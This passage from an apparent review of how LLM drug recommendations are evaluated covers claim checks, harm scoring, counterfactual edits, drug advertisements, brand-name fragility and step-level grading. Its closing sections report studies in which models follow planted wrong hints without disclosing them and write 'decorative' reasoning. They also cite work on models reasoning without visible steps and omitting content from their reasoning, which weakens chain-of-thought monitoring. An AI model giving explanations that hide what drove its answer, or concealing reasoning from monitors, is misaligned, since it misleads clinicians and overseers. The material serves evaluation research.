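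The pharmacists identified 16 claims and judged 13 of them true and three mostly true. Each model identified 13 claims and judged them all true. Ryan and colleagues report 86% agreement between each model and the experts. GPT-4o took 42 seconds, while the pharmacists took 18 minutes on average.

The 86% is a poor measure of safety, because the experts considered none of the answer's claims false. A program that marked everything as true would have done equally well. The problem with the answer was that it contradicted itself about when to stop isotretinoin. One passage told the woman to stop after a positive pregnancy test, while the conclusion told her to stop immediately, which is what the pharmacists wanted. GPT-4o had a separate instruction to look for contradictions but did not find this one.

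A second test used 20 short statements about drugs, half of them false. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 and OpenBioLLM-70B on 19. This is better evidence because the models had to reject false statements, but 20 statements are few. Even for a perfect score, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate extends down to 83%. The statements were also simple, such as whether sumatriptan, a migraine drug, treats dizziness. Finding a conflict between two parts of a long answer is a different skill, and it matters more to a patient who may act on the first instruction she reads.

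### Two ways to weigh a wrong flecainide dose

NOHARM relies on clinicians to decide how serious an error is. A cheaper method is to have language models score severity, but the scores depend on the model. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five small models score 2,849 medical answers, written by one of the five, for seven kinds of harm, from false information to loss of privacy. One model's scores for harm from false information averaged 0.4 times the group mean, and another's scores for social harm were about twice the group mean. Taking the median of the five scores limits the influence of any one model, but it doesn't help when most of the models miss the same harm.

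Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a method that does not judge correctness at all. A program searches an answer for risk-bearing language: instructions to start or stop a treatment, prohibitions, doses, calls for urgent care, high-risk drugs and overconfident statements. Each phrase has a weight set by hand. For an answer x with |x| tokens, the score is:

RSHS(x) = Σ w(p) × n(p, x) / (1 + log(1 + |x|))

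Here w(p) is the weight of phrase p, and n(p, x) is 1 if the phrase appears and 0 otherwise. The denominator keeps long answers from scoring high merely because of their length. A second measure compares the meaning of the question and the answer to identify risky advice that has little to do with what the patient asked.

The two methods score a wrong flecainide dose very differently. Suppose the woman's tests are normal, her cardiologist has decided to start the drug, and a panel rates starting at 50 mg every 12 hours as 8 and repeating the electrocardiogram soon afterwards as 9. The panel may also have listed 100 mg every 12 hours as a separate option, rated 1. Under NOHARM's rules, an answer with the right drug but a different dose gets half credit for the correct option.

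For the risk-language score, suppose that an instruction to start a drug and a prohibition each have a weight of 2, and a dose has a weight of 3. The third answer has 20 tokens, the last has 40, and the others have 30 each. The score uses the natural logarithm.

| Answer | Severity-weighted F1 | Risk-language score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mg, repeat the electrocardiogram | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 100 mg, repeat the electrocardiogram | 0.67 if the panel listed 100 mg, 0.93 if not | 1.13 |
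| 50 mg, no electrocardiogram | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| 50 mg, repeat the electrocardiogram, do not increase the dose without advice | 1.00 | 1.49 |

On the clinicians' scale, the score for the double dose depends on whether the panel listed it. If it did, recall is 28/32 and precision is 28/52, for an F1 of 0.67. If not, the answer loses only half the credit for the correct dose and scores 0.93. NOHARM reduces this risk by collecting bad suggestions from eight models, so a common mistake such as the tachycardia dose has a good chance of being on the list. A rarer mistake could still get half credit, however dangerous it was.

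The risk-language score is the same for 50 mg and 100 mg because both are doses. The sensible warning in the last answer raises the score, and leaving out the electrocardiogram affects it only by making the answer shorter. Doshi states explicitly that a high score does not mean the advice is wrong. The method is also untested on explicit doses, the feature that matters most here, because none of the three small FLAN-T5 models he compared gave one in 200 test questions.

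An answer that tells a patient to start a drug deserves more attention than one that explains how the drug works. A hospital could therefore still use risk-bearing language to decide which answers a pharmacist reads first, though the pharmacist would have to spot any wrong dose.

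## Experiments that change one detail of the case

A scoring list catches only the errors that its writer foresaw. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a model about the same case twice, with one detail changed, and comparing the two recommendations. They need to know only whether the change should affect the advice, so the test works even when there is no agreed best drug or dose. Farrow and colleagues used a similar method to test the grader, but they changed a detail of the answer instead of the question.

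### Which changes should matter

For the woman on fluoxetine who may need flecainide, a tester could try these changes:

| Change to the case | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|
| "Fluoxetine" becomes "Prozac" | No |
| An advertisement for another heart drug comes before the question | No |
| Sertraline replaces fluoxetine | Yes, the interaction is a weaker reason for caution |
| Her three tests have come back normal | Yes, she may be able to start at a low dose |
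| She had a heart attack three weeks ago | Yes, from "not yet" to "not at all" |

A useful test needs both changes that should alter the advice and changes that should not. A model that gave everyone the same advice would pass the first two rows, and one that changed its advice after every edit would pass the other three. The test must also compare the advice in enough detail. A program that recorded only whether the model said to start flecainide today would miss the effect of the heart attack, because the answer is "no" with or without it.

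Sometimes a tester can predict how much the recommended dose should change. One of Doshi's examples changes the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg in a question about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner. Doctors usually calculate this dose from weight, so it should double unless the hospital caps it. A tester can check the ratio without knowing the right dose, but a model would also pass if both its doses were ten times too high.

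An edit that looks harmless may still change which answer is medically correct. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, altered the patient's gender or tone and had clinicians judge both versions. The clinicians' majority verdict changed in about 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit, and the researchers excluded those cases from the comparison. In one task, GPT-4o's accuracy on the remaining cases still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded uncertain.

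### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even if nothing in the case has changed. Suppose a model advises waiting in 80% of its answers, whether the question uses "fluoxetine" or "Prozac". If researchers ask each version once, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that the two answers will disagree, although the name has no effect. To separate the effect of an edit from this random variation, researchers need to ask each version many times and compare how often the model gives each recommendation.

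*ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of repeated questioning. In early 2024, the researchers combined five heart and circulation conditions with five other illnesses to make 25 scenarios. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the ten best drugs in each scenario, and repeated every question ten times.

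They measured consistency with the Jaccard index, which is the number of drugs two lists share divided by the number of different drugs across both lists. Two lists of ten that share eight drugs contain 12 different drugs, so their index is 8/12, or 0.67. A model that gave the same list of ten every time would have named ten different drugs per scenario. GPT-4 named an average of 14.8, and GPT-3.5 named 12.4. The average index between the two models was 0.42, which is about the same as for two lists of ten that share six drugs.

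Five cardiologists then classified every drug, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.54). They approved about 85% of GPT-3.5's recommendations and 87% of GPT-4's, but GPT-4 recommended contraindicated drugs more often. For example, it suggested carvedilol, a beta blocker that can narrow the airways, for a patient with asthma and a past heart attack. Asking for ten drugs probably made such errors more likely, because few of these patients have ten good options.

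Both models are now obsolete, but more recent tools have also given inconsistent doses. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free tools to recommend antibiotic doses for three invented patients with kidney failure, two of whom were on continuous dialysis. One investigator asked each tool the questions three times, in new browser sessions, between July and September 2025. Three answers can be paired in three ways, so a fully consistent tool would score 3 in the second column.

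| Tool | Identical pairs, out of 3 | Average variation in daily dose | Agreement with investigators | Agreement with Lexicomp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 2.25 | 50% | 94.3% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 1.5 | 126% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 | 263% | 69.3% | 63.7% |
| Gemini | 0.75 | 248% | 27.9% | 5.7% |
| ChatGPT | 0.5 | 469% | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude | 0.25 | 108% | 69.3% | 27.7% |

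The variation is relative to the lowest dose, so ChatGPT's 469% means its highest daily dose was on average almost six times its lowest. In the worst case, the highest dose was 11 times the lowest. Claude's figure does not reflect the times it declined to give a dose.

Claude's agreement score falls from 69.3% to 27.7% when Lexicomp replaces the investigators' consensus as the reference standard. The consistency scores don't depend on the reference standard. But with only three cases and three runs per tool, the ranking of the tools is uncertain.

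### A drug advertisement before the question

Omar and colleagues, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, tested whether advertising affects a model's choice of drug (*Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, The Lancet Digital Health, November 2026). They used 33 cases written by physicians and 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, each model chose between four drugs for a patient. According to Jeannot's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), the advertisement came just before the case, was clearly labelled as paid for, and did not ask the model to recommend the product.

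In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. If the advertisement never caused a model to switch away from the drug, it changed about 19% (12.6 / 65) of the choices that would otherwise have gone to another drug.

The effect varied by company. It was more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from 0% to 100% of choices. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

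The advertisements mostly moved the choice from one acceptable drug to another, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. A check against labels or guidelines would probably have passed both answers, and only the comparison revealed the influence. The models' explanations did little to reveal it, since only 29.9% of sampled free-text answers mentioned the advertisement. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers.

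An advertisement may also contain true and relevant facts that a model could reasonably take into account. Comparing the advertisement with a neutral summary of the same facts would help separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of the information. The experiment also placed the advertisement in the model's input and asked only one question per conversation. A chatbot that shows advertisements beside its answers without giving them to the model would not create the same risk.

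### Brand, generic and invented names

A drug's brand name and generic name refer to the same active ingredient, so swapping them should not change the answer. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), using a question set called RABBITS. They replaced generic names with brand names in 726 questions from two medical examination collections, *MedQA* and *MedMCQA*, and two physicians removed questions that no longer made sense.

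Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet the larger models could match more than 97% of the brand names with their generic equivalents when asked directly. They did not always use this information to answer a medical question.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised the original questions. They found overlapping text for 99% of the *MedQA* test questions in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, but for only 34% of the *MedMCQA* questions. If memorised wording caused the drop in accuracy when the names changed, the drop should have been larger on *MedQA*, but it was larger on *MedMCQA*. Another possible cause is that brand names are rarer in training text, so models have learned less about the drugs under those names.

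Later results on wording are mixed, and the models tested are now old. In *BioPulse-QA* (2026), typing errors in questions about drug labels left the scores of all four models unchanged. Rewording the questions made little difference to three models but lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 from 0.91 to 0.83. *When helpfulness backfires* asked models for false medical information about 50 drugs, using requests that would make sense only if a drug's brand and generic names referred to different drugs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied every time, although they could match the names.

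When a real drug's name is replaced with an invented one, the model should change its answer and say that it doesn't know the drug. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real drug-name endings to meaningless stems to make names such as "dimicillin". Many of the ten models they tested treated these as real drugs, for example describing dimicillin as an antibiotic. The models were more cautious when the ending was also invented.

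To measure how far a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name, Mo and colleagues compare the probabilities it gives to the correct definition:

ending score = (P(invented stem, real ending) − P(both invented)) / (P(real name) − P(both invented))

If the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a small open model, relied mainly on the ending for 12 to 18% of drugs and showed little sign of specific knowledge about another 51 to 59%.

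Guessing a drug's properties from the ending of its name often works because drug names follow international rules, but it can fail on details that affect prescribing. Atomoxetine, a treatment for attention deficit disorder, has the same ending as fluoxetine but, unlike fluoxetine, does not significantly inhibit CYP2D6. A model that relied on the ending could wrongly warn that atomoxetine raises flecainide levels.

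### Withdrawn drugs and the use of sources

A drug's withdrawal from the market should change a recommendation even if nothing about the patient has changed. Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the option that best fits the condition is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning. They tested five open models without retrieval. They also built a system in which the same model proposes a drug, searches the web for its regulatory status and tries again if it finds a ban. These are the shares of questions on which each model chose the problem drug:

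| Model | Alone | With the status check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.1% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2% | 31.1% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.5% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.7% | 31.1% |

Osama and colleagues report higher error rates, between 90% and 99% for the models alone, but these include answers that named a different option. The instructions made refusal unlikely because they required the model to explain why the correct option was correct and to end with its letter. A boxed warning is also much weaker than a ban, and doctors still prescribe flecainide, which has one. So some of the choices that remained after the status check may have been drugs that are still on the market.

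Osama and colleagues asked four models that could search the web (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) about treatments for osteoarthritis and eye inflammation. GPT-5.3 chose rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of heart risks, even though it acknowledged the withdrawal in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose bromfenac, although the oral form had been withdrawn. A handful of conversations is too few to estimate an error rate.

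They do show that a model can find the decisive fact and still recommend a drug that the fact rules out. GPT-5.3's search would count as a success under retrieval recall, and a claim check would confirm its statement that rofecoxib had been withdrawn. The failure came afterwards, when the model recommended the drug anyway. A reader of the full answer would at least have seen the warning, but a program that extracted only the chosen letter would report the drug without it.

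The question format may have contributed. A model that sees four options may choose the one the question's author seems to have intended, even if it would not suggest that drug in answer to a doctor's open question. To test this, a tester could keep the case fixed, include "none of these" among the options, and present the question with and without the withdrawal notice in the retrieved text. If the model chose rofecoxib equally often in both versions, it would not be using the notice.

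### Kidney function, allergies and preferences

Models can also repeat a warning after the reason for it is gone. For example, metformin, a diabetes drug, is contraindicated when kidney function is very poor, so a model should drop that warning if a tester changes the patient's kidney function to normal. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) introduces MedPIC-Bench, a set of 467 questions. Some of them change a detail such as age, kidney function or another illness so that a safety rule starts or stops applying. Strong models often kept their original judgement, even when they recognised the new information.

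A model that always associates metformin with kidney damage gives the right answer for a patient with failing kidneys, but it could advise against a useful drug for someone whose kidneys are healthy. A test that includes only the first patient would not reveal this fault.

The position of a fact in the question can affect a model's advice. In the allergy experiment by Chen and colleagues, models usually avoided the unsafe drug when the patient's allergies came at the end of the question.

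Patients' preferences can matter too. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) added statements about preferences, such as a patient's tolerance for risk, to 22 cases drawn from clinical notes. All four models acknowledged the preference every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. It is hard to tell whether this is too little, because nobody knows how far each preference should have moved the advice. The design can show that a model responded in the right direction, but a clinician still has to judge the size of the response.

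### Stable answers that are wrong

A model can pass every test of consistency and still give poor advice. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which Sato and colleagues tested five models on more than 177,000 fictional patients. Each question specified the disease and the active ingredient, and the model had to name a product. Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products, but one product received an average of 97.5% of first choices.

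The answers barely changed with the patient's age, income or other characteristics, so a consistency test would score them highly. But the models mostly recommended expensive brands. In a simulation, following their recommendations would have added $55.6 million to annual pharmacy costs, roughly 11 times the original total. Comparing the models would not have revealed the problem either, because they largely agreed.

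Changing one detail can also make a case unrealistic. In a real record, worse kidney function usually comes with other abnormal blood results, lower drug doses and notes from a specialist. If a tester changes only the kidney result, the rest of the record still fits a healthy patient, and a model might reasonably treat the result as a laboratory error. Changing all the related details would make the case more realistic, but the tester could no longer tell which change affected the recommendation.

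## Errors inside multi-step reasoning

Changing one detail of a case can show that a model ignores a fact, but not which step of its reasoning failed. Most drug recommendations depend on several steps. A model can give good advice despite a bad step, or dangerous advice because of a single mistake, so researchers have begun to grade the steps as well as the answer. They have also tested whether the steps a model writes are the ones that produced its answer. In multiple-choice tests, the written steps often made no difference to the answer.

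### Good and bad routes to a flecainide dose

Suppose the woman's tests are normal, her atrial fibrillation has turned out to be paroxysmal with disabling symptoms, and her doctor now asks what dose of flecainide to start. A sound reasoning chain, meaning the series of steps that a model writes on the way to its answer, might be:

1. Flecainide is an option, because her heart is structurally normal and her fibrillation is paroxysmal.
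2. The labelled starting dose for this condition is 50 mg every 12 hours.
3. Fluoxetine inhibits CYP2D6.
4. CYP2D6 helps to break down flecainide, so her flecainide level may be higher than usual.
5. The fluoxetine label advises starting at the low end of the dose range.
6. She should start at 50 mg every 12 hours, not 100 mg.

A model might get step 4 backwards and write that fluoxetine speeds up the breakdown of flecainide, yet still recommend the labelled 50 mg. It would get full marks on a test that checks only the dose, but a doctor who believed the explanation might later raise the dose to compensate. Another model might take 100 mg from the label's passage on ventricular tachycardia at step 2, then describe the interaction correctly and still recommend double the right dose.

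Models can also recover from an early mistake. A model might write that flecainide and fluoxetine do not interact, because the flecainide label does not mention fluoxetine, then correct itself after reading the fluoxetine label. The recommendation and final explanation would both be sound, but a test that requires every intermediate step to be right, as one of CURE-Bench's planned measures does, would fail this answer.

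*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer reached through reasoning that contains a serious error. Step 5 contains an invented blood test result, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it, yet the final diagnosis of immature teratoma, a type of tumour, is correct. Anyone who copied the invented result into the patient's notes could mislead the next doctor.

### Six steps at 95% each

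If each of the six steps is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.95^6 ≈ 0.74. The calculation seems to show that a model with reliable steps will give a bad answer about a quarter of the time. Other assumptions lead to quite different results, even though every step is still right 95% of the time before any correction:

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
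|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.95^6 | 74% of chains have no error |
| All errors occur in the hardest 10% of cases, where each step fails half the time | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5^6 | 90% of chains have no error |
| Errors are independent, but only three steps affect the recommendation | 0.95^3 | 86% of recommendations escape error |
| Errors are independent, but the model corrects half of them | 0.975^6 | 86% of chains end with no uncorrected error |
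| Only three steps matter, and the model corrects half of its errors | 0.975^3 | 93% of recommendations escape error |

Errors tend to cluster in the same chains of reasoning because some patients are harder than others, and because a mistake at one step can cause mistakes at the next. If a model has a 5% error rate at each of six steps, the share of error-free chains could be as low as 70%, if no chain contained more than one error, or as high as 95%, if all six steps always failed together. A tester who knows only the error rate per step cannot tell where in this range the model falls.

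Self-correction is also less dependable than assumed in the table. *MamaReason* (2026) cites earlier studies of how later reasoning can preserve, improve or degrade an earlier solution. A model that corrected half of its errors but also replaced some correct steps with wrong ones would gain less than calculated.

Clinical reasoning may be a cycle rather than a chain. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), describes a cycle in which a doctor proposes explanations for the symptoms, works out what else each would predict, and uses the evidence to decide between them. Proposing an explanation that a test later rules out is part of this process, but multiplying the steps' error rates would count that proposal as a failure.

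### How many steps an answer has

Steps 3 and 4 in the flecainide example could be combined into one step ("fluoxetine can raise flecainide levels by inhibiting CYP2D6") or split into three. The choice affects every score based on steps. An answer with one mistake has 83% of its steps right if a grader divides it into six steps and 92% if the grader divides it into 12.

The way the text is divided into steps also affects the compounding calculation. At 95% reliability per step, a six-step chain would be error-free 74% of the time and a twelve-step chain only 54% of the time, but dividing the same text more finely cannot make it less reliable. If each of the six steps is split into two equally reliable ones, each new step must have a reliability of √0.95, or about 97.5%, to keep the total at 74%. A figure such as "95% per step" therefore means little without the rule used to divide the text.

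Researchers divide reasoning into steps in different ways. For explanations written by experts, Zheng and colleagues kept the experts' numbered steps. For reasoning generated by a model, they extracted relations between medical concepts and turned these back into a series of sentences. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, whose experiments appear below, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) told models to write no more than five steps.

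A single step can also combine a fact with an inference, and either can be wrong. Peng and colleagues illustrate deduction with the rule "High fever indicates infection," from which it follows that a patient with a high fever is infected. The inference is valid, but the rule has exceptions, such as heatstroke. A grader would have to check the rule, not just the logic, to catch the problem.

### Grading steps against case reports and web pages

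Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, compare models' reasoning with what doctors wrote in published case reports. Their test, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 cases, of which 957 concern diagnosis and 496 concern treatment. GPT-4o converted each report into a patient summary, a reference account of the reasoning, and the diagnosis or treatment. An automated grader, also based on GPT-4o, then produces three scores:

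- Efficiency is the share of a model's steps that add something new, instead of restating the case, repeating an earlier conclusion or wandering off the point.
- Factuality is the share of those useful steps that agree with medical sources. The grader searches the web for each step and summarises the top three pages before judging it.
- Completeness is the share of the case report's steps that also appear in the model's reasoning.

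Four evaluators checked samples of 100 for each of the three kinds of judgement and found the grader right 98%, 99% and 90% of the time. The 99%, for factuality, is only slightly better than the roughly 96% that approving every step would have scored if the sample resembled the treatment results.

The five models in the study date from late 2024 and January 2025. On treatment, most had factuality above 95%, but even the best, Baichuan-M1 and DeepSeek-R1, produced an acceptable plan in only about 31% of cases. False steps cannot explain most of this gap, because even if errors were independent and each step had a 95% chance of being correct, 74% of six-step chains would contain no errors.

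Missing steps may be part of the explanation, since completeness was generally between 70% and 80%. The answer key may also be part of it, because case reports often describe unusual patients and a disease may have several reasonable treatments. The grader for treatment plans uses web pages as well as the report, which should help it accept alternatives, but it may still have rejected some sound plans. Ren and colleagues likewise found a large gap between models' examination scores and their accuracy on decisions drawn from hospital records.

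Other MedR-Bench results also suggest that step scores and final accuracy are only loosely related. With all the test results available, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 98% for factuality on diagnosis and QwQ scored 84%, yet their diagnostic accuracy differed by less than 7 points. For rare diseases, DeepSeek-R1's treatment accuracy fell from 30.5% to 27.3%, while the models' reasoning scores barely changed.

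### Models trained to grade steps

A process reward model is trained to score each step of another model's reasoning. Developers use the scores to train models or to choose between several answers. Med-PRM, which Yun and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a medical version that uses retrieved text to verify steps.

Zheng and colleagues built *MedPRMBench* to test such graders. They began with correct reasoning for questions from seven medical collections and had language models insert 14 types of error, such as ignoring the patient's circumstances, changing a number, removing a safety check or deleting a step that later ones depend on. The test has 113,910 labelled steps across 6,500 questions, each with a correct and an altered chain of reasoning.

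The labels came from 86 physicians at leading Chinese hospitals, and a second physician checked almost every record. Pairs of physicians independently labelled a sample of 5,763 steps and agreed on 84.7% of them (kappa 0.69). This is substantial agreement, but they still disagreed on roughly one step in seven.

The final labels also depended on language models. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it, and they discarded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because the correction lacked this support. The discarded questions probably included some where the physicians were right and the models were wrong, so removing them may have made the test easier for language models.

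These are some of the results on the altered chains. The combined score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones:

| Grader | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | about 40% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on similar examples | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6% |
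| Meditron3 8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8% |

Zheng and colleagues report that Med-PRM often raises false alarms, but they don't give a rate. The approximate figures for Med-PRM and GPT-5.4 follow from their other two scores and the share of steps in these chains that are wrong, which is a little over a third. Med-PRM caught more errors than GPT-5.4, but it also rejected about 60% of the correct steps, so a pharmacist reviewing its warnings would spend much of the time on sound reasoning. A different threshold for rejecting a step might reduce the false alarms, but Med-PRM would then miss more errors.

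The trained Qwen3 model may have caught some errors by recognising how they were made. It caught 81% of errors in chains based on experts' explanations and 69% in chains based on generated text. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that it does more than recognise altered generated text. But a sentence written by a language model may stand out more among an expert's sentences, which would produce the same result. The medical training also raised the model's score on a test of errors in mathematical reasoning from 10.8 to 55.3, which is better evidence that it learned something general.

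Its false alarms show that assuming independence can be misleading. It rejected 4.8% of the correct steps in the altered chains. The unaltered chains average about eight steps, so if it rejected their steps independently at the same rate, it would raise a false alarm in about a third of them. It raised one in only 2%, so its false alarms were concentrated in chains that also contained real errors.

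Step scores were of limited use for choosing the right answer. Zheng and colleagues had three models answer examination questions 64 times each and compared ways of picking one answer. Weighting each vote by its step scores improved on a simple majority by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. Picking the single answer with the best step scores did worse than the majority in five of six comparisons. A grader that is good at finding planted errors may still be poor at identifying the correct conclusion.

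### Different routes and missing steps

A valid step can lose marks because it does not appear in the reference reasoning. Suppose the reference for the flecainide case attributes the low dose to the interaction with fluoxetine. A model might also sensibly suggest measuring the flecainide level in the woman's blood. That suggestion would earn nothing for completeness in MedR-Bench, and a model that offered it instead of the reference steps would score lower.

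Knowledge graph paths, which Xiang and colleagues use as a reference, have the same limitation. Judging each step on its merits, as the physicians did for *MedPRMBench*, avoids the problem. A reference would also avoid it if it separated essential steps, such as noticing fluoxetine, from those that are only one way of reaching the answer.

*FaithMed* (2026) assesses reasoning with criteria from evidence-based medicine, which do not require a model to follow one particular line of reasoning. They cover whether the model asks a clear clinical question, finds evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews the decision. A medical expert edited the criteria, and a language model applies them. The scores reflect how well a model follows this procedure, but it could follow every stage and still copy the wrong dose from a label.

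Missing steps are harder to grade than wrong ones because there is no sentence to mark. In *RxEval*, for example, GPT-5.4 overlooked a recorded heparin allergy. In *MedPRMBench*, the trained Qwen3 model caught 97.5% of errors involving numbers but only 53.4% of missing prerequisites and 68.8% of missed safety checks. It was weakest on missing steps, the kind of mistake that accounted for most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

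Including examples of missed safety checks in the training data raised the share of these errors caught by 20 points compared with similar data that lacked them, while false alarms on correct reasoning chains rose by only 1.6 points. The gain for missing prerequisites was 7 points.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote out, even if that reasoning has no wrong or missing steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that only an experiment can test whether it did.

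Afolabi and colleagues planted hints in 100 questions from *MedQA*. They added a line stating that a particular option was correct, chose a wrong option, and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the hint:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
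| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

A model might reasonably trust a user who states the answer outright, so these figures do not show that it would follow every weak suggestion. The lack of disclosure is more worrying, because someone who read only the explanation would usually find medical arguments for the wrong option and no sign of what had changed the answer. Real questions often contain hints too. For example, the woman's doctor first asked about flecainide because a cardiologist had suggested it.

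Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler influence, giving the models three examples in which the correct answer was always option B. This had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1 to 2% of cases.

In another experiment, each step of a model's reasoning had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They took this as evidence that most of the stated steps did not determine the answer, but examination questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. For example, one question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and a model could use all these clues and still give the same answer without one of them.

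Their finding that deletions helped more often than they harmed is also weaker than it sounds. It compares the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of right answers that they made wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers. Overall, the deletions lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

In a larger study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of 14 models on four collections of medical questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted a neutral sentence, then had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy changed by no more than about 1.7 points for 12 of the models. The models could still see the question, so they may have solved it again and ignored the damaged reasoning. Asking for written reasoning did not usually improve accuracy for the nine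 open models without special reasoning training.

Xu and colleagues also changed clinical details in the questions, such as the patient's age, the severity of the illness or whether a symptom was present. In 72.9% of these tests, the model neither mentioned the new detail nor changed its answer. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer.

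Keeping the same answer was usually defensible. Two clinicians reviewed 197 changed questions and found none where both thought the correct option had clearly changed, so the 72.9% is not an error rate. A model might also have considered the new detail without writing about it. But the damaged-reasoning experiment supports the same conclusion, and it does not depend on which words a model repeats.

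Most of the 14 models are small or old. For the three commercial ones, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers kept only the answers. Multiple-choice questions may also need less reasoning than an open request for a drug and dose. The results are good evidence that a model can write a convincing medical explanation that has no effect on its answer, but they do not show how often today's leading models do this when recommending drugs.

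Estimates of how often explanations are honest also depend on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an analysis in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. It also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may therefore report one kind of influence and leave out another.

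### Solving problems with less visible reasoning

Stronger models depend less on written steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that several properties that let people oversee a model through its reasoning and actions are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any working, solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.

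The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed, these tests do not show how often models omit content unprompted.

The trend may well continue. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predicted text better also reasoned better without written steps, as did models with certain design changes. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model.

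None of this work tested drug recommendations. But choosing the woman's flecainide dose takes only a few short steps, so a model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without writing out its reasoning could probably choose the dose that way too. A reader could not then tell from the explanation beside the dose whether it was an accurate account of how the model chose or a plausible case for a choice it had already made.

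### Using a rationale as evidence

Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it did not drive the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful. If a model correctly explains that fluoxetine inhibits CYP2D6, a pharmacist can confirm the interaction in the fluoxetine label and use it to check the dose, even if the explanation did not drive the model's answer.

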